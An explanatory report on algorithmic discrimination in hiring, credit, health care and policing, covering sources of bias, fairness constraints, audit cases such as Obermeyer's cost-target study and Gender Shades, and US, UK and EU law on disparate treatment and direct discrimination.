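# Classifying algorithmic discrimination and applying fairness constraints in machine learning

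## Automated decisions, protected groups and a worked hiring example

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when a computer model used to make or guide decisions about people unjustifiably disadvantages members of a legally protected group, such as a race, a sex or an age group. Employers use models to sort job applications, lenders to grant or refuse credit, hospitals to choose patients for extra care, and courts to help set bail. A fairness constraint is a condition on a model's behaviour across groups or individuals that the model must meet while its developers make it as accurate as possible.

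Developers need such constraints because an accurate model can still discriminate. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a credit model that maximises a lender's overall profit but still refuses creditworthy minority applicants. Its training data reflect redlining, the old practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods because of who lived there.

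### How a model turns past cases into decisions

A developer starts with records of past cases. Each record contains features, which are the facts available at the time of the decision (years of experience, a test result, a degree), and a label, which is the outcome the developer wants to predict. In hiring, the label might be whether the person did the job well. A training procedure then searches for the formula that most closely reproduces the labels from the features. A new applicant has features but no label yet, so the formula is used to estimate it.

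Logistic regression, a common formula of this kind, shows the mechanics. It gives every feature a weight, adds up the weighted features, and treats the sum as the logarithm of the odds that the applicant is qualified:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the estimated probability that the applicant is qualified, the x's are the applicant's features, and the b's are numbers learned in training (b₀ is a fixed starting amount and the rest are weights). A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a sum of 1 about 0.73, and a sum of −1 about 0.27.

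The probability p is the applicant's score. To turn scores into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold above which the employer selects an applicant. A common choice is 0.5, according to the chapter *Score Functions, Calibration, and Fairness*, but an employer with few vacancies may well set it higher. The threshold is separate from the model, so moving it changes which applicants the employer selects but not their scores.

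Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) observe in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* that an ordinary examination has the same structure. The questions correspond to features, the marker adds up the marks, sometimes with weights, and the pass mark is the threshold. They write A for the demographic attribute, Y for the true outcome, R for the score and D for the decision based on it. Much of the confusion in arguments about fairness comes from failing to distinguish Y, R and D. Y is what the employer wants to know, R is an estimate of Y, and D determines what happens to the applicant.

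### Protected attributes and proxies

A protected attribute is a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, that the law forbids using as a basis for certain decisions. *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* by Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini lists the grounds in US federal law as race, colour, religion, nationality, sex, marital status, age and pregnancy, with separate statutes for credit, housing and employment.

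A proxy is a permitted variable that carries information about a protected attribute. Ruggieri and colleagues give an invented example in which postcode is a proxy for race. A bank's records do not include race. The bank puts 25% of people across New York City in its bad-credit class, but it puts 95% there in one neighbourhood where, according to the census, 80% of residents are Black. Of every 100 residents in that neighbourhood, five are outside the bad-credit class. Even if all five are Black, 75 of the 80 Black residents, or 94%, are in the class, more than three times the citywide rate. An analyst can establish this without knowing any customer's race, provided that the people in the bank's records resemble the neighbourhood's census population. A model can use the same connection between postcode and race, so deleting the race column gives little protection.

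### The hiring example

An employer receives 2,000 applications, 1,000 each from groups A and B, which differ in a protected attribute. A model scores all the applicants, and the employer selects those who score above a threshold. An applicant is "qualified" if they would do the job well, regardless of their score. In group A, the employer selects 400 of the 500 qualified applicants and 100 of the 500 unqualified ones. In group B, the employer selects 210 of the 300 qualified applicants and 70 of the 700 unqualified ones.

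Every such decision falls into one of four cells. A true positive is a qualified applicant whom the model selects, and a false negative is a qualified applicant whom it rejects. A false positive is an unqualified applicant whom it selects, and a true negative is an unqualified applicant whom it rejects. "Positive" and "negative" refer to the model's decision, and "true" and "false" to whether it was right.

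| | True positives (qualified, selected) | False negatives (qualified, rejected) | False positives (unqualified, selected) | True negatives (unqualified, rejected) | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Group B | 210 | 90 | 70 | 630 | 1,000 |
| Both groups | 610 | 190 | 170 | 1,030 | 2,000 |

A false negative hurts a capable applicant, who is turned down, while a false positive hurts the employer, who makes a poor hire. The model decides 1,640 of the 2,000 cases correctly, or 82%, but that percentage doesn't show how the mistakes are distributed between the two groups.

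The base rate is the share of a group that truly has the outcome the model predicts. In this example, it is 50% in group A and 30% in group B. The example does not specify why the rates differ, but unequal schooling or the way the employer advertised the job could produce such a gap. Whatever its cause, the gap creates much of the later difficulty, because several of the conflicts between definitions of fairness would disappear if the base rates were equal.

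The table is unrealistic in one respect. An employer learns how the people it hired performed, but not how the people it rejected would have performed, so it can only estimate the false negatives and true negatives. Robert Guion ran into this problem in 1966, when he wrote about employment tests. He defined unfair discrimination as people who are equally likely to succeed at a job not being equally likely to get it. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that nobody can observe a probability of success directly, so someone has to model it, and the model may be flawed.

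### Where the subject comes from

One of the earliest known cases of algorithmic discrimination used handwritten rules rather than machine learning. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to do the initial screening of applications. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* describes how he studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants, wrote rules that imitated their choices, and in 1979 had the program and the human assessors grade the same applicants. They agreed in 90 to 95% of cases, and by 1982 the program did all the initial screening. The application form did not ask about race, but the program deduced it from surname and place of birth, as Lowry and Macpherson (1988) explain in *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal.

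Late in 1986 Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, asked an administrator who was running the program to change one applicant's details. Collier (2020), in *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls that the applicant scored 19 as a white man and 37 as a non-white woman, on a scale where a high score meant rejection. The 18-point gap fits the penalties that IEEE Spectrum reports from the official inquiry, which were 15 points for a non-European name and an average of 3 points for being a woman. Collier had improvised a paired test, an audit that submits cases that are identical except for a signal of the protected attribute.

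He and a colleague, the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body with powers under Britain's Race Relations Act. The commission published its findings in February 1988, and the school accepted that the allegations were proven, according to a minister's answer in Hansard's *St George's medical school* (1988). Each year, as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

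Lowry and Macpherson insisted that the program had added no bias of its own and had only reproduced the selectors' existing bias. The 90 to 95% agreement measured how closely the program copied the assessors, including their prejudice, though the school's administrators had taken it as proof that the program could replace them. St George's was not the worst offender. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Unlike its neighbours, St George's had written down its preferences in a form that an inquiry could read.

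Research on the general problem predates the case. *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness* (Ochigame, 2020) traces risk scoring of people back to American life insurers, which began charging different rates by race in 1881. It then covers proposals for parole prediction in the 1920s and 1930s and the spread of statistical credit scoring from the 1960s. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, specialists in educational and employment testing developed several of the mathematical definitions of fairness now in use, most of them between 1966 and 1976. Hutchinson and Mitchell say this work then lapsed because there were competing definitions and little basis for choosing among them.

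Computer scientists studied the problem separately. In *Discrimination aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) showed formally how apparently harmless rules can combine with background knowledge to yield discriminatory ones, as in the postcode example, and tested their method on a German credit dataset. The method searches past decisions for rules in which an unfavourable outcome becomes more likely when membership of a protected group is added to the conditions. An analyst sets the ratio at which the increase counts as discrimination. This search can find discrimination that averages conceal. For example, women as a whole might get credit on the same terms as men while older women find it very hard to get a car loan.

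Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned from detecting discrimination to preventing it. They required a classifier to treat similar individuals similarly, and gave the requirement a precise form. Let d(x, y) be a distance between 0 and 1 that expresses how much two people differ for the task at hand, and let M(x) and M(y) be the probabilities with which the classifier assigns them each outcome. The constraint is

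D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. With the simplest choice of D and a yes-or-no decision, two applicants at distance 0.1 may differ by at most 10 percentage points in their chance of selection. Within that limit the organisation may pursue its own ends, and finding the best permitted classifier is a standard optimisation problem that a computer can solve efficiently. The hard part is the distance. Somebody has to decide which applicants are alike, and Dwork and colleagues, who suggested that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might do it, counted this among the most challenging aspects of their scheme. Their framework also marks a change in what people meant by fairness. In the 1970s, as Ochigame recounts, US insurers had equated a fair price with an accurate prediction of risk, whereas researchers now generally treat fairness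 as a limit on the pursuit of accuracy or profit.

The subject stayed small until 2016, when ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program US courts use to predict reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. Two years later, news broke that Amazon had scrapped a recruiting tool that favoured men. Lenders and Oloo (2024) sorted 1,570 papers for *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* and found that work on criminal justice and employment rose after these stories, though the only evidence of a link is the timing. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) analyses a smaller, later collection, with 53 papers from 2021, 145 from 2023 and 156 from 2025. Language models drove much of the recent growth. The attention is uneven. Lenders and Oloo found only eight papers in fifteen years that concentrated on disability, and nearly half the papers in the later collection had a first author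 in the United States. Anyone who borrows a method from this literature should check whether its assumptions hold for the group and country they are studying.

### The order of the work

To correct a model like the employer's, a developer first finds the source of the disparity, since faulty labels need a different repair from a proxy among the features. The developer then classifies the discrimination. It is disparate treatment if the model treats people differently because of a protected attribute, and disparate impact if a rule that is neutral on its face has an unjustified unequal effect on a protected group. This classification limits which corrections the law allows. Next, the developer chooses a fairness criterion, which specifies what quantity should be equal between groups or between similar individuals. The developer needs this criterion before changing the data, the training or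 the decisions that follow from the scores. Finally, the developer checks the result on cases that were not used in making the correction. If the disparity persists or has moved to another group, the developer looks for its source again.

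## Finding where the bias comes from

Two models can show the same disparity and need different repairs. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) gives a hypothetical example in which a medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men, and a colleague finds that his model rates women as less suitable for a job. Both collect more records of women. This improves her model, which was trained on too few female patients, but doesn't change his, because he trained it on biased ratings by human assessors and the new records contain more of the same ratings.

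The cause of bias is often easier to find in a model than in a person. In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, a September 2026 essay, Kim and Eisler point out that a model's outputs are reproducible, so an investigator can measure bias under controlled conditions. An investigator can't test a manager's overall impression of a candidate this way. But testing a model requires access to it and its data, which companies often keep private.

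### Three taxonomies and their disagreements

Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996), in *Bias in Computer Systems*, called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. They sorted bias by origin. Preexisting bias comes from society and its institutions, technical bias from the system's design, and emergent bias from its use, for example when the users differ from those the designers had in mind. They wrote mainly about hand-programmed systems, so training data play little part in their scheme.

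*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) examines machine learning from the standpoint of US employment law. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) had already set out their scheme for tracing sources of bias to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces that law. The scheme follows the developer's steps: defining the problem, learning from examples, choosing how much detail to record, and handling proxies. Barocas and Selbst added masking, in which an employer uses an innocent-looking variable to hide an intention to discriminate, but they thought unintentional discrimination was far more common.

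In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) extended the analysis to the model's testing and use, and named six sources of harm. Their 2021 version names seven. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) applies all seven to software that identifies people by voice.

The eight points of entry below draw on all three schemes.

| Where bias enters | Barocas and Selbst | Suresh and Guttag |
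|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | Defining the problem | Measurement bias |
| Past decisions used as labels | Tainted examples | Measurement bias |
| Unrepresentative sample | Skewed examples | Representation bias, or evaluation bias if the fault is in the test data |
| Features that describe one group less well | Granularity | Measurement bias |
| Proxies for a protected attribute | Proxies | No separate category |
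| One model for unlike groups | No separate category | Aggregation bias |
| Use outside the intended setting | No separate category | Deployment bias |
| Feedback from the model's own decisions | No separate category | Part of measurement bias |

Some of the differences are only in terminology. Suresh and Guttag use "proxy" for any measurable stand-in for something developers cannot observe, such as a credit score for creditworthiness. Barocas and Selbst use the word more narrowly, for variables such as a postcode that reveals race. This report uses the narrower sense.

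Definitions of bias also differ in other ways that affect the diagnosis. Suppose pregnant women make up 5% of a medical dataset and 5% of the patients. Barocas and Selbst define a skewed sample by comparison with the population, so they would find nothing wrong with this one. Suresh and Guttag would still call this representation bias, because the model has few cases of pregnancy to learn from. They use "historical bias" for harm that arises without any error in the data, when a model accurately reproduces an unjust world. Friedman and Nissenbaum's "preexisting bias" covers both historical bias and the prejudice of the assessors at St George's, though better labels would help only in the St George's case.

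### The target and the labels

A developer has to turn a vague aim, such as finding good employees, into something a computer can predict. Reasonable people disagree about what "good" means, and each definition can affect protected groups differently. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) studied how data scientists settle these questions in their everyday work, and why some formulations are chosen even when others seem morally preferable.

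A well-documented case of a badly chosen target comes from US health care, where hospitals used a commercial model to pick patients for a programme of extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the risk scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. The model did not use race. At the 97th percentile of risk, the hospital's threshold for automatically identifying patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

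The bias came from training the model to predict medical costs when the programme was meant for people with complex health needs. The model predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients faced more barriers to getting care. The model therefore gave them lower scores than equally sick White patients. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the cut-off were equally ill in both groups. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

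The researchers then trained three models that differed only in their target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost, such as emergency visits, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers to test a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with White patients with the same score, by 84%.

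Chronic conditions are an imperfect target too, since a hospital can count only the illnesses its doctors have diagnosed. But if doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the true gap is larger than the measured one. Laboratory results for diabetes and kidney disease also showed a gap in the same direction. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a later tool, AEquity, that identified the least biased of the three targets using data from only 1,024 patients. A developer could run such a check before building the full model.

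An investigator can detect a badly chosen target by taking people from different groups with equal scores and comparing them on another measure of what the decision is for. The fault can be corrected by training the model to predict a different target. A model can have this fault even if it predicts its chosen target well, as the cost model shows.

Labels can also be wrong even when the target is right. If an employer wants to predict performance but its records contain managers' ratings, the model learns the managers' opinions. If managers recognise only 80% of the capable people in group B, one in five will be mislabelled, and collecting ten times as many records won't change that proportion. The investigator should find out who produced the labels, then compare them with something that depends less on opinion, such as sales or a work sample marked without names. If people who do equally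 good work have different ratings, the employer needs new labels.

Amazon's recruiting tool is often cited as an example. Reuters reported in October 2018 that the company had begun building it in 2014 to give applicants one to five stars. Its engineers trained the models on CVs the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. The models marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. The engineers made the models neutral to those terms but could not be sure that they would not discriminate in other ways. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

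The published account is consistent with more than one cause of bias. The models may have seen too few successful women, or they may have learned from biased hiring decisions. More CVs from women would help only in the first case. Neutralising particular words addresses only proxies for gender and leaves either cause in place.

### Samples, features and proxies

A model is most accurate for the people who appear most often in its training data. Suresh and Guttag cite ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. About 45% of them came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and a model trained on them was worse at recognising a "bridegroom" in pictures from India or Pakistan. An unrepresentative test set can hide this weakness.

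Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Existing test collections contained few darker-skinned women (7.4% of the images in one and 4.4% in another), so the researchers assembled 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Across the three companies' products, the worst error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. This gap would have been hard to see with the older collections, because if darker-skinned women are 4.4% of the test images, a program that fails on 34.7% of them and on nobody else is still right 98.5% of the time.

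The three companies responded quickly to the publicity. When Raji and Buolamwini retested them for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. Better data could not settle whether software should guess gender from a face at all, and in 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire its feature for doing so.

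To detect an unrepresentative sample, an investigator compares each group's share of the data with its share in a census or survey, as the Coleridge Initiative's *Bias and Fairness* recommends, and reports errors separately for each group. If a group's errors fall as its number of records increases, the developer should collect more records for that group. Where that isn't possible, reweighting the existing records is a partial substitute.

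Sometimes there are enough records, but they contain the wrong details. Barocas and Selbst give the example of an employer that relies on the reputation of an applicant's university. Members of some protected groups attend prestigious universities less often, so the employer overlooks more of their capable candidates. It could learn more from a test of the relevant skills, but unlike checking a degree, testing costs money.

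In this case, adding records does little good, but adding features may help. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) used this difference to build a diagnostic method in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* They estimate how a group's error rate would change with more records and compare that with the effect of more features. If the error levels off well above that of other groups as the developer adds records, the features are the more likely cause.

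Proxies are harder to deal with because they may also be accurate and useful. Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would leave, found that the distance between home and work was one of its best predictors. Distance, like a postcode, also carries information about race, so Evolv left it out, though other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst describe such models as "too good" because they reveal real differences in how society distributes the traits an employer wants.

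An investigator can look for proxies by training a second model to predict the protected attribute from the permitted features. If it succeeds, the investigator can remove the suspected features, retrain the original model, and measure how its accuracy and the disparity change. A feature that adds much disparity and little accuracy is easy to give up, but if it adds a lot of both, the decision can't be made on statistical grounds alone. Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious way to decide how strong a link to a protected group is too strong, or how relevant a feature must be to justify keeping it.

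### Unlike groups and unfamiliar settings

Using a single formula for everyone assumes that each feature means the same thing for every group, which is often untrue in medicine. Suresh and Guttag give the example of HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes. Its levels differ in complex ways between ethnic groups and between the sexes, so one formula for predicting complications may suit no group well, even if the data include equal numbers of patients from each.

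Bias can arise when a feature's relation to the outcome differs between groups. An investigator can test for this by fitting the model separately to each group and checking whether the weights and accuracy differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, the developer can let the formula vary by group or find features with a more stable meaning. Hiding group membership from the model doesn't fix the problem, because the model then has no direct way to account for the difference. In employment and credit, however, the law may restrict the use of a protected attribute even for this purpose.

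The training method can make bias worse. In 2021, Suresh and Guttag added a category for this called learning bias. They cite experiments in which shrinking a model to save computing power, or training it to reveal less about individuals, reduced accuracy most for the kinds of people or examples that were rare in the data. An investigator can check for this by comparing each group's errors before and after such a change.

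A model can also pass every test and still cause harm in use. Courts have used scores designed only to predict reoffending when deciding how long a sentence should be. Users may trust a score too much, or follow it only when it confirms what they already believe. To find such problems, an investigator has to compare the final decisions with the scores, and compare the people the model now assesses with those in its test data. Retraining may not help, and the organisation may have to change what its staff see or stop using the model for that purpose.

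Language models are especially prone to this mismatch because companies can put them to many uses with a written instruction. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave several models paired CVs. Instructions to avoid bias worked in simple tests, but when they added realistic details, such as a description of the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates.

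### Feedback from the model's own decisions

Some models help to produce the data from which they later learn. The standard example is PredPol, a program that told US police forces where to patrol. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain that it treated crimes like earthquakes followed by aftershocks. The predicted rate of crime in an area at time t was

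λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μ is the area's background rate, the tᵢ are the times of past recorded incidents, θ is the strength of the aftershocks, and ω is how quickly they fade. Every recorded incident raised the prediction for a while. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats an objection to the analogy: seismographs are everywhere and detect an earthquake wherever it happens. Police officers discover crime only where they are.

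In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) simulated the use of a predictive policing program against drug crime in Oakland, California. They compared police records with an estimate of drug use based on public health surveys. Estimated drug use was roughly equal across racial groups, but the program would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents. It kept sending officers back to neighbourhoods they had already policed heavily.

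Ensign and colleagues proved why this can happen, using a model in which an urn contains red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the only officer to the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. If crime is equally common in both areas and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split of patrols is equally likely. If the crime rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, the patrols eventually all go to B. The goal was to divide patrols in proportion to crime, which would give A 47.6% of them.

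Residents' reports weaken the loop because they don't depend on where the officer goes. Under the paper's formula for this case, A gets 46.4% of patrols if reported and discovered crimes count equally, which is close to the goal. With reports at a tenth of the total weight, A gets 37.6%, and at a hundredth, only 9%. These figures assume that residents of both areas report crime equally reliably. Under the researchers' remedy, the more often the program sends officers to an area, the less likely it is to add the crimes they discover there to its data.

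Evidence from actual policing is less alarming. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed a randomised trial in Los Angeles and found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days with and without PredPol's predictions. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol, and the trial compared its program with existing police practice, which may itself have been biased. Los Angeles dropped the program in 2020, and the company, renamed Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023.

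Employers face a milder form of the problem. If a model wrongly rejects a certain kind of applicant, the employer gets no record of their performance that could correct the error. A gap between groups may come from this problem if it widens each time the developer retrains the model, or if it is absent from data the model did not influence. The employer can gather such data by hiring a few applicants at random from just below the threshold and recording how they perform.

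### Harms of allocation and harms of representation

Most of these cases concern harms of allocation, in which a system withholds a job, a loan or medical care. Harms of representation occur when a system demeans or stereotypes a group, whether or not anyone loses an opportunity. Suresh and Guttag take this distinction from earlier work by Barocas, Crawford and colleagues. They illustrate both harms with a search engine that shows more advertisements about criminal records when users search for names common among African Americans. The stereotype is a harm of representation, and if a lender sees the advertisement and turns the person down, the person also suffers a harm of allocation.

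Accurate data do not prevent harms of representation. In 2018, 5% of the chief executives of the 500 largest US companies were women. Google could have matched that proportion in its image results for "CEO", but it chose to show more women. It could not have settled the matter by measurement, because the choice was about which picture of the world to present.

Language models link the two harms because organisations use the models' descriptions of people to make decisions. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models in Long-Term Care*, took the case notes of 617 older people receiving social care in London, swapped the genders, and had models summarise both versions. Summaries from Google's Gemma emphasised health problems more often in the versions about men, using words such as "disabled" and "complex", and tended to understate women's needs. Summaries from Meta's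 Llama 3 showed no such difference. Councils allocate care according to need, so a milder description could mean less help, though the study measured the summaries' wording, not social workers' decisions. A check of selection rates would not reveal the problem until people had already received too little care.

### Why equal selection rates do not repair a wrong target

A fairness constraint acts on whatever the model predicts. In the hiring example, the employer selects 780 people: 500 from group A and 280 from group B. To select the same share of each group while keeping the total at 780, it would need 390 from each, so it would have to add 110 of the 720 group B applicants it had rejected. Of those 720, 90 are qualified.

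If the score ranks the rejected applicants perfectly by their ability to do the job, the extra 110 will include all 90 qualified people. But if the developer trained the model to predict how long employees stay, and this is unrelated to ability among these applicants, the employer can expect only about 14 qualified people among the 110 (110 × 90/720). The selection rate is 39% in both groups either way, so it does not show whether the employer is choosing the right people.

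A hospital using the health-care model could likewise have reserved a share of places for Black patients and filled them in order of predicted cost, but it would still have passed over very sick people whose care had been cheap. But when the target is sound and the gap reflects a real difference, such as unequal schooling, new labels will not close the gap. The employer then has to decide how far its selection should offset the difference and whether the law allows it to do so.

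## Deciding whether a model treats people differently: disparate treatment

In the hiring example, the employer's model selects 50% of group A and 28% of group B. Disparate treatment depends on whether the employer turned someone down because of race, sex or another protected attribute, which the gap alone doesn't show. A model can discriminate in this way even when selection rates are equal. If women send in stronger applications than men and the model lowers their scores for being women, the two effects may cancel out.

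### Intent in US law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on employment discrimination, forbids employers from refusing to hire someone "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. US courts understand disparate treatment as intentional discrimination. Employers rarely announce their intent, so the Supreme Court has set out ways to infer it. The textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* describes one of them. A rejected applicant first shows that she belongs to a protected class, was qualified, and that the job stayed open or went to someone outside the class. The employer must then give a legitimate reason for rejecting her, and she wins if she can prove that this reason is a pretext.

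A Stanford AI Lab guide, drawn from federal enforcement manuals, describes the evidence that can support a claim of disparate treatment. One kind compares people in similar situations. If an employer's rule is to dismiss anyone charged with theft, but it dismisses a Black employee and only suspends White employees on the same charge, a court can infer that race was the reason for the difference. Statistics can also support a claim, for example if a company employs no Black secretaries in an area with many Black applicants, but they rarely prove an individual's case by themselves. The most direct evidence is a biased statement, or a failure to correct discrimination that the employer knew or should have known about.

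Failure to correct is especially relevant to models because they have no motives of their own. An employer that learns its model marks down women and keeps using it gives a court grounds to infer intent. Stanford AI Lab goes further and suggests that a company could supply direct evidence against itself by building a hiring tool on a language model it knows is biased without adding safeguards, though this is not settled law.

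Intentional discrimination doesn't require hostility. Suppose a bank wants to predict its customers' incomes and knows only their sex. The most accurate formula predicts the average male income for every man and the average female income for every woman. If the bank lends on that basis, it is explicitly classifying people by sex, and US law can treat that as disparate treatment even if nobody at the bank thinks badly of women.

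Courts often ask whether a decision would have been different "but for" the protected attribute. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court used this reasoning to hold that an employer who dismisses someone for being gay discriminates based on sex. If the employer dismisses a man for being attracted to men but would keep a woman attracted to men, changing the employee's sex changes the outcome.

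### Direct discrimination in the UK and the EU

The equivalent concept in the UK and the EU is direct discrimination, which does not require intent. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, it means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) argues that researchers who start from US law have underestimated how much direct discrimination covers.

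The standard illustration is *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990). The council gave free swimming pool entry to people who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, so a man of 61 had to pay when a woman of the same age did not. The rule referred only to pension age, but it was direct sex discrimination. UK law also covers bias the decision-maker is unaware of. *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (Kelly-Lyth, 2023) cites a UK Supreme Court judgment under which an employee has a direct discrimination claim if a manager's implicit bias affected the outcome.

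The classification affects whether an organisation can justify the discrimination. An employer can justify indirect discrimination, the UK and EU counterpart of disparate impact, if it has a good enough reason. It can almost never justify direct discrimination, except where the job itself requires a particular characteristic. Accurate predictions are no defence to direct discrimination. In 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that insurers could not use sex to set premiums, although sex helps to predict claims. Legislators have made some exceptions, such as allowing UK financial companies to use age when pricing risk.

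Most writing about algorithms has nonetheless concentrated on indirect discrimination. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argued in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022) that some common forms of algorithmic bias may instead be direct discrimination. With the computer scientist Hilde Weerts, they then worked out when using a proxy would count as direct discrimination. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts et al., 2024) starts from cases in which courts found a criterion to be "inextricably linked" to a protected attribute. Pregnancy is linked to sex in this way, as is marriage to sexual orientation in a country where same-sex couples cannot marry. A credit model there that gives married applicants higher scores would therefore discriminate directly against gay applicants.

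Courts have not drawn the boundary consistently. UK judges ask for an "exact correspondence", meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected attribute. Not everyone with the attribute has to be disadvantaged. The pool's rule disadvantaged only men, but it made no difference to most men. The Court of Justice has been more flexible. In a 2021 case it held that a workplace ban on all visible religious, political and philosophical signs was not direct discrimination, because anyone may have a religion or belief. It thought a ban on large, conspicuous signs might be direct discrimination, because some religions require a head covering, even though such a ban would also prohibit a large political badge.

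Weerts and colleagues conclude that the courts require a nearly certain link between a criterion and a protected characteristic, not just a statistical tendency. For example, a Muslim woman can say that she would not wear a headscarf but for her religion, while a person who lives in a mostly Black neighbourhood cannot say as confidently that they would live elsewhere but for their race. This is an interpretation of the cases, and no court has stated it as a rule.

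Mezei and Träger, by contrast, consider direct discrimination relatively rare in AI. In *The Digital Equality Turn in the EU*, they treat proxies such as postcode and hobbies as a source of indirect discrimination. The two accounts largely agree about these proxies, since neither a postcode nor a hobby corresponds exactly to a protected group. They differ over how often a model will contain a closer proxy, especially when several features combine.

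Disparate treatment requires the protected attribute or its proxy, even a perfect proxy, to have a significant influence on the decision, though it need not be the main cause. In one UK case, a manager dismissed a woman after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that if she had been a man, she would never have been in the relationship and so would not have lost her job. The tribunal rejected her claim because the reason for the dismissal was the end of the relationship, and her sex was only part of the background.

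### Questions to ask about a model

An investigator can turn both bodies of law into questions about a model.

| Question | Where to look | US disparate treatment | UK and EU direct discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the protected attribute an input? | The list of features and their weights | Likely, if it counts against the person | Yes, if it leads to less favourable treatment |
| Did someone choose a proxy to stand in for it? | Design records, messages, rejected versions | Yes, if they chose it to disadvantage the group | Yes for an inextricably linked proxy, whoever chose it and why |
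| Does the output change when only the group signal changes? | A paired test | Evidence of a difference in treatment, from which a court may infer intent | Evidence that the attribute was the reason |
| Did someone mean the model to disadvantage the group? | Statements, and what the employer did after a warning | Usually essential, unless the model classifies people openly | Not required |

Barocas and Selbst call the deliberate use of a proxy "masking", and an employer can do it through any of the sources of bias in the previous section. An employer that wanted to avoid hiring women could set the target as unbroken years of service, knowing that women more often leave work to care for children. It could also train the model on a sample in which few women had done well. In the US, either would be disparate treatment even though sex is not a variable in the model, because the employer chose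 the target or the sample for its effect on women.

Masking is hard to prove because a masked model may look exactly like one whose developer made the same choices innocently, so the investigator needs the development records as well as the finished model. If a developer tried several targets and kept the one that rejected the most women, although another was just as accurate, the employer should have to explain why. In the UK and the EU, the motive matters much less if the proxy is close enough to the protected attribute.

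### Why deleting the attribute does not settle the matter

US scholars have generally assumed that leaving protected attributes out of a model is enough to avoid disparate treatment, as long as nobody chose the other variables in order to discriminate. Weerts and colleagues accept this as a description of US law but not of EU law. The assumption does not adequately describe how models behave in any jurisdiction.

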